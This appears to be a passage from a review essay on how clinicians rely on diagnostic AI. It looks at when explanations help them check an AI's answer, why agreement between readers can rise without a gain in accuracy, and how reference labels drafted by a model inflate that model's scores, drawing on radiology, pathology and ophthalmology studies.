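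Experiments that varied the difficulty of checking provide stronger evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On hard mazes, they accepted wrong answers less often with an explanation, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Larger payments for right answers also reduced over-reliance, unlike the bonuses in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The participants were not clinicians, and anyone can confirm a maze's answer by eye.

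Fok and Weld also hold that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A rationale that a language model makes up after giving its answer can still help if it leads the doctor to a sign that settles the diagnosis. But the doctor may confirm that a sign is present and still be unsure of the diagnosis.

### An eye-screening model with checkable evidence

Some medical images contain small signs that an expert can recognise at a glance. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, often begins with microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. They are easy to overlook in a photograph of the whole retina but easier to judge when someone points them out.

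Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network that divides the photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores to produce its output. A penalty during training keeps most patch scores near zero, so a few patches account for most of the result. The software draws boxes round up to 12 of the highest-scoring patches. These boxes show part of the actual calculation, unlike a map computed afterwards, and each is small enough for a doctor to inspect for a lesion.

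Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions, deciding whether each photograph showed any retinopathy. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 75% of them.

| | Unaided | Prediction and confidence | With boxes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
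| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

These results roughly fit the verifiability argument. The boxes seemed to help most with mild disease, where the signs are hard to find but a box can mark them, and did not help with healthy eyes, where a box cannot prove that disease is absent. They also saved about four seconds per photograph. However, the 12-point gain on mild disease over the prediction alone could be due to chance (p = 0.13), as could the smaller overall gain. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper. If the ophthalmologists completed the conditions in the order listed, practice could explain part of the improvement and the time saved.

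Djoumessi and colleagues detected no harm when the model was wrong, but each condition included only 90 such readings. Even if all 90 were independent, the study could have missed a change of about 15 points. The ophthalmologists were also faster with boxes when the model was wrong. This could be because they checked efficiently, or because they accepted the model's output without verifying it, as Prinster's team suspected happened in their chest X-ray experiment.

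Two clinicians examined 30 confident false alarms and found that the boxes typically contained real abnormalities, including microaneurysms, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A doctor could therefore check the boxes, find them accurate and still be misled about the patient.

With boxes, the ophthalmologists were slightly more accurate than the model, which scored 75%, but the difference is within the margin of error. In dermatology, explanations did not bring clinicians up to the AI's level. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a melanoma study and found that clinicians given AI support with explanations were 7.1 points more accurate than clinicians alone but 3.3 points less accurate than the AI alone. With AI support but no explanations, they were 8.4 points more accurate than clinicians alone and 2.1 points less accurate than the AI.

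### Experience and time pressure

Clinicians need relevant knowledge to check an AI's explanation. A geneticist who does not know how Kabuki syndrome affects the eyebrows cannot use a heatmap that highlights them to check the AI's answer. Experienced clinicians may also be more willing to overrule the AI, as the very experienced radiologists were in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

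*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined both experience and time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate came with example images and markings on the cells. For half the images in each session, the experts had a ten-second countdown.

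An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong along with the AI. The percentage would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. In another 29 estimates, an expert who had been wrong alone was right with the AI's advice. By this threshold, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error of the estimates.

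The 7% probably includes some ordinary inconsistency between sessions, which the study could not measure because no group repeated the task unaided.

Experts abandoned correct judgements in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the time pressure of a countdown. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), but with so few cases, this could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

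Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but giving the AI more weight may have been partly sensible, because experts working alone were also less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6. Noisier first estimates would also predict the final ones less well, which could shift the weights even if the experts relied on the AI no more than before. A ten-second timer is also an imperfect substitute for a long list of waiting cases.

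Experts with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five years on a measure of reliance that runs from 0 to 1. But only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience, and relying less on the AI also means taking less of its good advice. The experiment also cannot show whether explanations helped experienced pathologists more, because every AI-assisted estimate came with the same examples and markings.

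Experience with a particular system can have the opposite effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the software was usually right or were checking it less.

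### What clinicians ask to see

Surgeons seem more interested in how certain an AI is than in which parts of an image influenced its output. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from pituitary surgery on which an AI had outlined nearby structures. The surgeons rated five ways of explaining the outlines on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.18 to a map of the AI's certainty about each area, 4.08 to a certainty percentage for each structure and 3.62 to a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. They did not rank the saliency map significantly above the outlines alone.

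A certainty map could show a surgeon which part of a boundary to check with another instrument. Certainty may also be more informative than saliency, as model confidence was in Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray data. But surgeons would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. One participant asked whether 75% was enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s but reject it if they scored in the 90s, which would itself be a form of anchoring.

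The displays were mock-ups with invented values, and the surgeons made no decisions with them, so the ratings show only what surgeons liked. Khan and colleagues do cite follow-up simulations in which certainty displays may have improved surgeons' trust and performance.

A Norwegian case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), found a different way to make an AI's output useful. The researchers spent 18 months with a team developing an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. Then the AI gave a risk of 1% for an infant who slightly worried them, and one clinician asked to see what the model had seen.

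The team then noticed that the clinicians settled disagreements among themselves by replaying a few seconds of video until they all saw the same thing. The developers added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk parts. In one video the clinicians found a clenched fist, which they knew was usually a coincidence without other signs. Like the boxes on the retina, the graph divided the output into pieces an expert could judge.

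The clinicians judged one infant's risk to be low, and the AI then gave a risk of 76%. They watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. This is how a checkable explanation ought to work, and the clinicians saw it only after reaching their own decision. But Sporsem and colleagues studied only nine infants and three clinicians and did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the closer monitoring was warranted.

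Clinicians may even prefer conditions that protect them less. The AI-first veterinary radiologists found the AI useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% for the human-first group, although the AI-first group was the one that anchored on the flags. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on measures that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer, in which participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

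The table compares these conditions. A stronger rating means only that the direction of the effect is clearer, because few of the studies measured what explanations add to an AI's answer.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a reading first | Usually less influence from the AI, whether right or wrong; little change in accuracy | Moderate for influence, weak for accuracy | Some physicians still replaced better answers with worse ones |
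| Explanation is easier to check than the case is to solve | Less over-reliance | Good for mazes, weak for medicine | Real signs can support a wrong diagnosis, and a missed lesion leaves nothing to check |
| Clinician has more professional experience | Less reliance on the AI | Moderate | Experienced clinicians may also reject good advice |
| Clinician has little time | More weight on the AI | Weak, from one experiment | Extra weight is sensible if unaided judgement also gets worse |
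| Display shows certainty instead of saliency | Higher ratings from surgeons; effect on accuracy unclear | Moderate for preference, weak for performance | The model may be confidently wrong |
| Clinician can compare parts of the output with the image or video | More re-examination; possibly better detection of mild disease | Weak, from two small studies | Checking a part may not settle the diagnosis |

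## Why experts can agree more without being more accurate

If two radiologists agree more often after seeing the same AI output, the AI may have led them both to the right answer or to the same wrong one, and the rise in agreement alone can't show which.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose two radiologists judge a set of X-rays, half of which show disease. Each radiologist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the films and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they guessed, they would agree on half, so the correction for chance gives:

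kappa = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

Both radiologists then get an AI that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. On each film, each radiologist has a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer and otherwise keeps their own. Their accuracy stays at 80% because the AI is as accurate as they are. But on a quarter of the films both adopt the AI's answer, so they agree. On the rest they agree 68% of the time, as before. Overall agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76%, and kappa to 0.52. The share of films that both get wrong doubles to 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8%.

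A real improvement in accuracy could produce the same kappa. Two independent radiologists who were each right 86% of the time would also agree on 76% of the films, but both would be wrong on only 2%.

For yes-or-no questions, accuracy and agreement together reveal the shared errors. Every disagreement contains exactly one error, and every shared error contains two, so:

both wrong = average error rate − (disagreement rate / 2)

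In the example with AI, this gives 20% − 12% = 8%. If accuracy doesn't change, every two percentage points of extra agreement add one percentage point of shared error.

### Agreement with and without AI

Several studies have measured how much clinicians agree with each other, with and without AI. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five physicians look for fractures at the top of the thigh bone on 82 X-rays of young children. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 11 radiologists classify masses in or near the ovary as benign, borderline or malignant. *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four radiologists grade the proportion of glandular tissue in the breast, which is linked to cancer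 risk but is not a diagnosis. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) tested six readers on prostate scans. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) had 13 physicians look for eight kinds of abnormality in unborn babies.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI | Accuracy without and with AI |
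|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Box and confidence score | 0.49 | 0.61 | 79%, 84% |
| Ovarian masses | Probabilities and heatmap | 0.17 to 0.78 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 72%, 88% |
| Breast tissue grade | Percentage of glandular tissue | 0.36 | 0.59 | 64%, 79% |
| Prostate MRI | Location of suspected lesions | 0.58 | 0.57 | Area under the curve 0.86, 0.87 |
| Fetal ultrasound | No explanation | 0.26 | 0.72 | Area under the curve 0.69, 0.91 |

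Most of the agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two readers. The ovarian figures are the lowest and highest kappas for any pair of radiologists, and the fetal figures are Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. The rows are therefore not comparable.

None of these studies compared readers who saw the AI's answer with an explanation to readers who saw the answer alone, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Agreement rose steeply in the fetal study without any explanation, so an answer alone can be enough to raise agreement. In the hip, ovarian and breast studies, everyone read without AI first, so practice could also have increased agreement.

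The hip fracture result looks like a real improvement. Agreement rose, but accuracy rose enough that shared errors fell. Working back from the published kappas and accuracies, two physicians were both wrong on about 9% of the X-rays without AI and on 6% or 7% with it. (The abstract attributes the kappas to the junior readers only, but the calculation also gives a fall for that group.)

The ovarian result is harder to interpret. Given the mix of diagnoses, a kappa of 0.86 means that even the two radiologists who agreed least gave the same diagnosis for about 93% of patients. With AI, the radiologists were wrong about 12% of patients on average. Two radiologists with that error rate would have agreed on no more than 79% of patients if their errors were independent. If they disagree about only 7%, they must share at least 70% of their errors. A second opinion from a colleague who also used AI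 would therefore have caught fewer than a third of the mistakes.

Some shared errors are unavoidable, because some masses mislead everyone. The total number of shared errors may have fallen, since without AI the radiologists were wrong about 28% of patients. But Wu and colleagues suspect that the near-perfect agreement reflects automation bias. The radiologists probably converged on the AI's stated diagnosis. The heatmaps are unlikely to explain the agreement, because an expert judged that they highlighted irrelevant areas in 76 of the 340 patients.

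In the breast tissue study, copying the AI cannot explain the whole improvement. The two senior radiologists matched the reference grade in 88% of cases when they used the AI, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Across all four radiologists, 112 readings changed from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong.

AI does not always increase agreement between readers. The six prostate readers saw the AI's output immediately after recording each score, and they changed only 35 of their 600 scores. Fifteen changes lowered a suspicious score, and five of those patients had significant cancer. Eight changes raised a low score, and only one of those patients had significant cancer. These changes did about as much harm as good, which is consistent with agreement and accuracy both staying about the same.

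In an earlier study of the same AI platform by Winkel and colleagues (2021), agreement on whether a scan reached the higher suspicion threshold rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.36. Ponsiglione and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the studies. The earlier readers had a break between sessions, used an older version of the scoring system and were judged against a consensus of experienced radiologists. The 2026 readers also worked at a specialist cancer centre and may have had less to gain. In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, nine clinicians using a different prostate system became both more accurate and more consistent.

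Some studies report a kappa that measures something other than agreement between readers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, tested three surgeons on Risser staging, which uses the growing edge of the pelvis to estimate how much more a teenager with a curved spine will grow. The surgeons saw the AI's answer together with a Grad-CAM heatmap, so this study can't separate the effects of the two either. The surgeons' kappas for agreement with an expert consensus rose from 0.71, 0.55 and 0.43 to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.71.

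With AI, two of the surgeons were each wrong on six of the 50 X-rays. If they were wrong on the same six, they agreed on every X-ray, and a second opinion would expose none of the errors. If their errors didn't overlap, they disagreed on 12 X-rays, and a second opinion would expose every error. The published kappas fit both possibilities.

### Whether pointing to the same place produces the same reading

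A heatmap could make readers agree more by drawing their attention to the same spot. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) examined how radiologists interpret what is highlighted. The study used occlusion maps, which highlight the parts of a lung CT scan that change the AI's malignancy score most when covered. The researchers showed 36 radiologists these maps for 20 cases, five of which the AI had misclassified, and asked them to describe the highlighted regions in their usual vocabulary.

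The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas, but only five (12%) received the same basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from everyone who described them. Unanimity is a demanding test, because each area drew about 25 descriptions on average. Even if each radiologist had a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would agree only about 28% of the time. Average agreement on the label is more informative. It was about 70% for cases the AI had classified correctly, 66% for benign cases it had misclassified, and 50% for malignant cases it had misclassified, although these differences could be due to chance.

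Pointing to the same place therefore did not produce the same reading. Some radiologists saw a nodule where others saw a blood vessel, and those who saw a nodule described it in different ways. Each radiologist saw only one slice of the scan, which makes a vessel harder to tell from a nodule. The study also had no condition without maps, so we can't tell whether the maps increased or reduced disagreement.

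The radiologists also knew the AI's classification. For the three benign cases that the AI had classified as malignant, they used several terms associated with cancer more often than for the other benign cases. The AI's classification may have influenced them, or those three nodules may have looked more suspicious, which would also explain the AI's errors.

### How to tell whether agreement improved for good reasons

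A convincing study would use an independent reference standard. The ovarian study comes close, because the patients in its external test had tissue diagnoses. In the fetal study, the reference standard was the majority view of three experts who judged the same still images as the readers, so a misleading image could have led both groups to the same error. In the breast tissue study, the reference grades were based on outlines that another model drew and experts corrected.

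The study would also report results separately for cases where the AI was right and wrong. The worked example shows why this is necessary.

| | Without AI | With AI, all films | With AI, AI right | With AI, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each radiologist is right | 80% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| The radiologists agree | 68% | 76% | 82% | 52% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 8% | 1% | 36% |

When the AI is wrong, agreement falls, because one radiologist often follows the AI while the other doesn't. Yet both radiologists are wrong on the same case nine times as often as they were without AI. Researchers therefore need to count these shared errors as well as split the agreement figures by whether the AI is right.

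Morisset and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the fetal software, report that the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers agreed with it on about 70% of the abnormalities it missed and about three-quarters of its false alarms, but these shares include mistakes that the readers would have made without the AI.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that agreement among radiologists examining children with brittle bones rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. When at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 situations. This figure is more reassuring, but it leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

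A simple warning sign is that readers agree with each other more than with the correct answer. On a yes-or-no task, this means that two equally accurate readers share more than half their errors. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, AI raised pathologists' average kappa with the reference standard from 0.675 to 0.73, and their average kappa with each other from 0.616 to 0.736. Agreement among the pathologists rose about twice as much as agreement with the reference. The pathologists graded tissue on a scale with several categories, so the yes-or-no rule is only a rough guide here.

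He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured shared errors directly. They randomly assigned 336 medical trainees to learn and then practise lung cancer diagnosis with or without AI. The trainees judged 30 CT scans whose diagnoses had been established by surgery or three years of follow-up. When an unaided trainee misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 trainees in the group had misread it too. Among trainees who had AI only while judging the scans, the average was 26.

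The researchers also simulated majority votes by groups of three trainees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and groups 70.5%. With AI during reading, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and groups 82.6%. Groups with AI were 2.3 points less accurate than they would have been if their members had made errors independently, compared with 5.1 points for groups without AI.

Unlike the radiologists in the worked example, who adopted right and wrong answers equally often, the trainees contradicted the AI in 67% of readings when it was wrong and 23% when it was right. Without the AI, many of them had misread the same scans. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans and corrected many of those errors. However, only five scans tested how the trainees responded to its mistakes, and experienced radiologists may respond differently. The AI also showed an outline of the nodule, a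 probability and seven measurements together, so it is unclear which of these helped.

Trainees who had AI only during training became more accurate individually, reaching 71.0%, but their groups were 6.4 points less accurate than they would have been if members' errors had been independent. He and colleagues suggest that learning from the same annotated examples led trainees to approach cases similarly. If so, AI could make colleagues' errors more alike even after they stop using it.

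### Why a second reader needs to make different mistakes

In double reading, the second reader is meant to catch the first reader's errors. Suppose a third expert correctly settles every disagreement in the worked example. With AI, the share of films sent to that expert falls from 32% to 24%, but the share with a wrong final answer rises from 4% to 8%. The department would see fewer disputes and no change in either radiologist's accuracy, but twice as many errors would reach patients.

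In NHS breast screening, about one in ten women with cancer have their cases sent to arbitration, and some of them could miss that review if AI led both readers not to recall them.

Agreement would also become weaker evidence that an answer is right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that agreement points to a correct answer if individual accuracy is above chance, but that majority votes work well only if errors are not highly correlated. In the example, two radiologists who agree are right 94% of the time without AI and 89% with it.

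Hiding readers' decisions from each other doesn't make their judgements independent if they both see the same software's advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a new form of social influence because many people can privately consult a single source. Similarly, two radiologists who have never discussed a case may have taken the same advice about it from the software.

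A sufficiently accurate AI would still make the pair safer. If the radiologists in the example still adopted its answers half the time, shared errors would return to 4% at an AI accuracy of about 91% and fall below 3% at 95%. The real threshold is probably higher, because films that mislead a good AI are likely to mislead radiologists too.

A hospital can also keep the AI's judgement separate from the radiologist's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a method in which a person and an AI judge independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges and the majority answer is used. With the accuracies in the example, this method is right on about 90% of films and needs a second radiologist for only 32%.

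Disagreements with the AI are worth this extra work because either side may be right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants were right in 145 of the 319 readings where they and the AI disagreed (45%), and junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%). Always accepting the AI's answer would have corrected more errors than it introduced, but it would have overturned all of those correct judgements.

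### When consistency is useful in itself

Consistency can matter more than accuracy when doctors track change. If software always measures a lung nodule as 1 mm too large, it will still measure 3 mm of growth correctly. But if two radiologists who are accurate on average each read one of the scans and err in opposite directions, they could make a stable nodule appear to grow, or hide real growth. Consistency also makes treatment fairer, since whether a teenager gets a brace should not depend on which surgeon staged the X-ray.

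Some categories are partly conventions. Breast tissue varies gradually from one grade to the next, and the top grade begins at 75% glandular tissue because the grading system defines it that way. Doctors who apply this cutoff differently can't easily compare their patients, even if each has a reasonable view of the tissue.

A consistent error is also easier to correct than a scattered one. The AI in the study by Jiang and colleagues gave too low a grade to 26 of the 36 women who belonged in the top grade, and underestimated the glandular tissue in that group by about 10 percentage points on average. But its percentages ranked the women in nearly the same order as the reference did, so a hospital might correct many of these errors by lowering the AI's cut-off for the top grade. To choose the new cut-off, the hospital would need reliable measurements that did not come from the AI.

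## Reference standards made or scored with AI output in view

A hospital that checks its software against labels the same software helped to produce will miss some of the software's faults. To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need a reference standard that the test did not influence. This rule long predates medical AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term incorporation bias for the error that arises when a test forms part of its own reference standard and so looks more accurate than it is.

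One of the paper's examples is a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if the surgeon decided to operate on it. Surgeons usually look at the scans before deciding, so a suspicious scan could lead to an operation that then counted as proof of the fault. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008) calls the same definition probably reasonable, since no other generally accepted standard existed.

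Diagnostic review bias is a less direct form of the same problem. The reference test is separate, but the person interpreting it knows the result of the first test and may search harder for disease when that result was positive. AI can cause both kinds of bias. If an expert accepts an outline that the AI drew, the AI's output is part of the standard. If the expert sees the AI's outline and then draws a new one, the AI may have influenced where the expert looked.

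Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, warns that this bias can raise or lower a test's apparent accuracy. When an AI model drafts the labels, the bias will usually raise that model's score and lower the scores of everyone who disagrees with it for good reason.

Independence is also different from accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding inflammation at the root of a tooth, gives the example of a three-dimensional dental scan read by someone who has not seen the ordinary X-ray. That reading is independent of the X-ray, but such scans still miss about one in ten cases that tissue would confirm. An AI-drafted label can be correct without being independent, but a high score against it can't show whether it is correct.

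### From proposal to label to score

The opening section described a model that is wrong on 10 of 100 cases and scores 96% because reviewers correct only four of its errors. More generally, if reviewers never spoil a correct proposal:

score = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)

Here *a* is the model's true accuracy and *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewers correct. The score equals the true accuracy if they correct every error, but any model scores 100% if they correct none.

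Suppose a competing model answers the same yes-or-no question correctly in 93% of cases and makes its mistakes independently. It matches 93% of the 94 correct labels and almost none of the six wrong ones, so it scores about 88%, and a hospital choosing by score would buy the less accurate model.

The developer might then retrain the first model on the edited labels. If the model learns them perfectly, its true accuracy on these cases rises to 94%, because the four corrections were right. Its score rises to 100%, because the edited labels contain the same six errors, so the developer can no longer measure how much the editing improved the model. When the retrained model drafts labels for new patients, it will tend to repeat the kinds of error that reviewers missed last time, and the reviewers will have no new reason to notice them.

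This way of working has become common. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning. They describe a shift from people making labels to people checking labels made by a model, and report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to disagree with it.

The clearest measurement of the effect on scores comes from outside medicine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers for a pre-registered experiment. In the main part, workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none.

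Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1. This measure combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it found, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but they scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people had made with its suggestions in view. A second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against labels made with its own suggestions.

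The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The suggestions didn't save time, though workers who saw them felt more confident.

The themes were subjective and the workers were not experts, so a pathologist with a clear definition would probably be swayed less. GPT-4 may also have found themes that people had missed. If so, 0.79 would be nearer the truth than 0.47, but the rise is not evidence of this, because it would also have occurred if people had simply copied the model.

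### Outlines of retinal lesions

Doctors face a similar temptation when they outline hundreds of tiny spots by hand. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) studied photographs of the retina from people with diabetic eye disease. In the first phase, three senior retina specialists each outlined four kinds of lesion on 51 photographs without AI. In the second, three doctors corrected a model's proposed outlines on 16 of the same photographs.

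The researchers measured overlap as the area that both doctors marked divided by the area that either marked. The average overlap was 0.16 when the doctors worked without AI and 0.71 when they corrected AI proposals.

Several causes of the low overlap of 0.16 are trivial. One specialist used a contrast-enhancing display more often than the others and marked about four times as many haemorrhages. The drawing tool's brush started at 10 pixels wide, and many lesions were drawn at exactly that size. Some "microaneurysms" were specks of dust on the camera, which appeared at the same spot in different patients' photographs. Even when two specialists marked the same lesion, their outlines typically differed in position by about a third of its width. On lesions that at least two specialists had found, the overlap was 0.47.

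The specialists still agreed about the disease. When they graded its severity by eye, their agreement was 0.92 on a chance-corrected scale. It fell to 0.74 when the researchers calculated grades from each specialist's outlines by applying the official rules literally.

The 0.71 largely reflects outlines that the three doctors kept from the model, not similar outlines they drew themselves. About 90% of the lesions in the corrected versions came from the model's proposals, and the doctors changed the shape of only 4 of the 448 proposed lesions they kept. Two doctors who both leave the model's outline of a lesion unchanged overlap perfectly on it, even if the outline is wrong. The doctors added few lesions of their own, and no two of them added the same one.

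The doctors did reject some of the model's errors. The model was poor at identifying cotton-wool spots, pale patches where nerve fibres are swollen, and the doctors removed 13 of the 14 it proposed. But they often differed over what to remove. Of the 37 proposals that anyone deleted, only nine were deleted by more than one doctor.

In the second phase, two junior doctors also replaced two of the three senior doctors. Less experienced doctors may have been readier to accept the model's proposals, and no one tested how well the juniors agreed without AI. The specialist who took part in both phases still added 20 haemorrhages to the proposals, about as many as the model had found, while the two juniors added one between them. The specialist kept this habit when working with AI proposals, which is some evidence against wholesale anchoring. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues say they did not test whether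 the doctors trusted the proposals too much, and suggest giving annotators several versions of the proposals and comparing the corrections.

Whether the gain in agreement is good depends on which disagreements disappeared. Nothing of medical value is lost when an AI outline removes differences caused by a 10-pixel brush. But disagreement over whether a lesion is a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage can reflect real uncertainty. Specialists who had both marked a small red lesion agreed on its type only 45% of the time. Two of them reviewed the disputed lesions together and still could not settle them. Colour photographs often can't show which type a lesion is, and the clinical reference is a separate test with injected dye. If all three doctors leave the model's label in place, the dataset will record an uncertain lesion type as certain.

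This study also contains a real example of the loop. Its photographs come from MAPLES-DR, a public dataset that experts originally labelled by correcting a model's proposals. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues trained a simple model on one part of that dataset and scored it on another, where its overlap with the labels was 0.43. They compare this with the specialists' 0.16 and remark that models seem to reproduce expert annotations more closely than other experts do. But the specialists drew the outlines used for the 0.16 from scratch, whereas the model was scored against labels that began as machine output, which are easier for another model to match. This makes the comparison unfair to the specialists, though it can't explain the whole gap, since models entered in a competition on a different dataset reached 0.55 to 0.65.

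### Labelling with and without the AI's draft

Unlike the retinal study, *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had the same doctors label the same cases with and without proposals. The study used 893 written pathology reports. Its software uses a language model to turn each report into a table of facts for a cancer registry, such as the type of operation and whether the tumour reached the edge of the removed tissue. To create the reference standard, two pathologists edited a draft that a language model had filled in, and a third settled their disagreements. The two pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without the draft.

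The draft made almost no difference to kappa. Chow and colleagues calculated the change separately for each pathologist, organ and type of information, which gave 93 comparisons. The average change was +0.015 and the median was zero. Kappa rose in 14 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in 72. They conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

A comparison like this can rule out that the high agreement (an average kappa of 0.844) came mostly from the shared draft, but the draft could still have influenced the labels in ways that kappa doesn't show. If both pathologists would have read a report as "margin clear" but both accept the draft's "margin involved", they agree in either case, so kappa stays the same while the label changes. To detect this, researchers need to compare both sets of labels with the draft. They could also score the model on the same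 196 reports against each set, and the difference between the two scores would estimate how much the draft had inflated the result.

The comparison has other limits. The same two pathologists labelled the 196 reports both ways, so they may have remembered some answers. The reports covered ten organs, with roughly 20 reports for each, so any kappa for a single organ is imprecise. The two pathologists and the adjudicator are co-authors of the paper. Chow and colleagues' 92.0% score for their software is still based on labels from the pathologists who saw the draft.

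The 0.015 and the jump from 0.16 to 0.71 are compatible because the two studies involved different tasks. A pathology report usually states whether the margin is clear, so two careful readers will find the same answer with or without help. Readers marking the edge of a blurred red dot have no written answer to find and must judge it themselves. A draft can influence labels most where people working alone would disagree, which is also where an independent standard is hardest to obtain.

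Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, tested quality more directly. An experienced radiologist outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans of injured patients, both from scratch and by editing a model's outlines, at least two weeks apart. Editing took a median of 69 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for outlining from scratch. A second radiologist, who didn't know how each outline had been made, gave the edited outlines an average of 8.4 on a nine-point scale and those made from scratch 7.8. The model's unedited outlines also averaged 7.8.

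Human labels are not always better than a model's. In an earlier project, the same group found scans on which the expert had missed a pocket of blood that the model had marked. An expert who edits a good draft from a model may combine the strengths of both.

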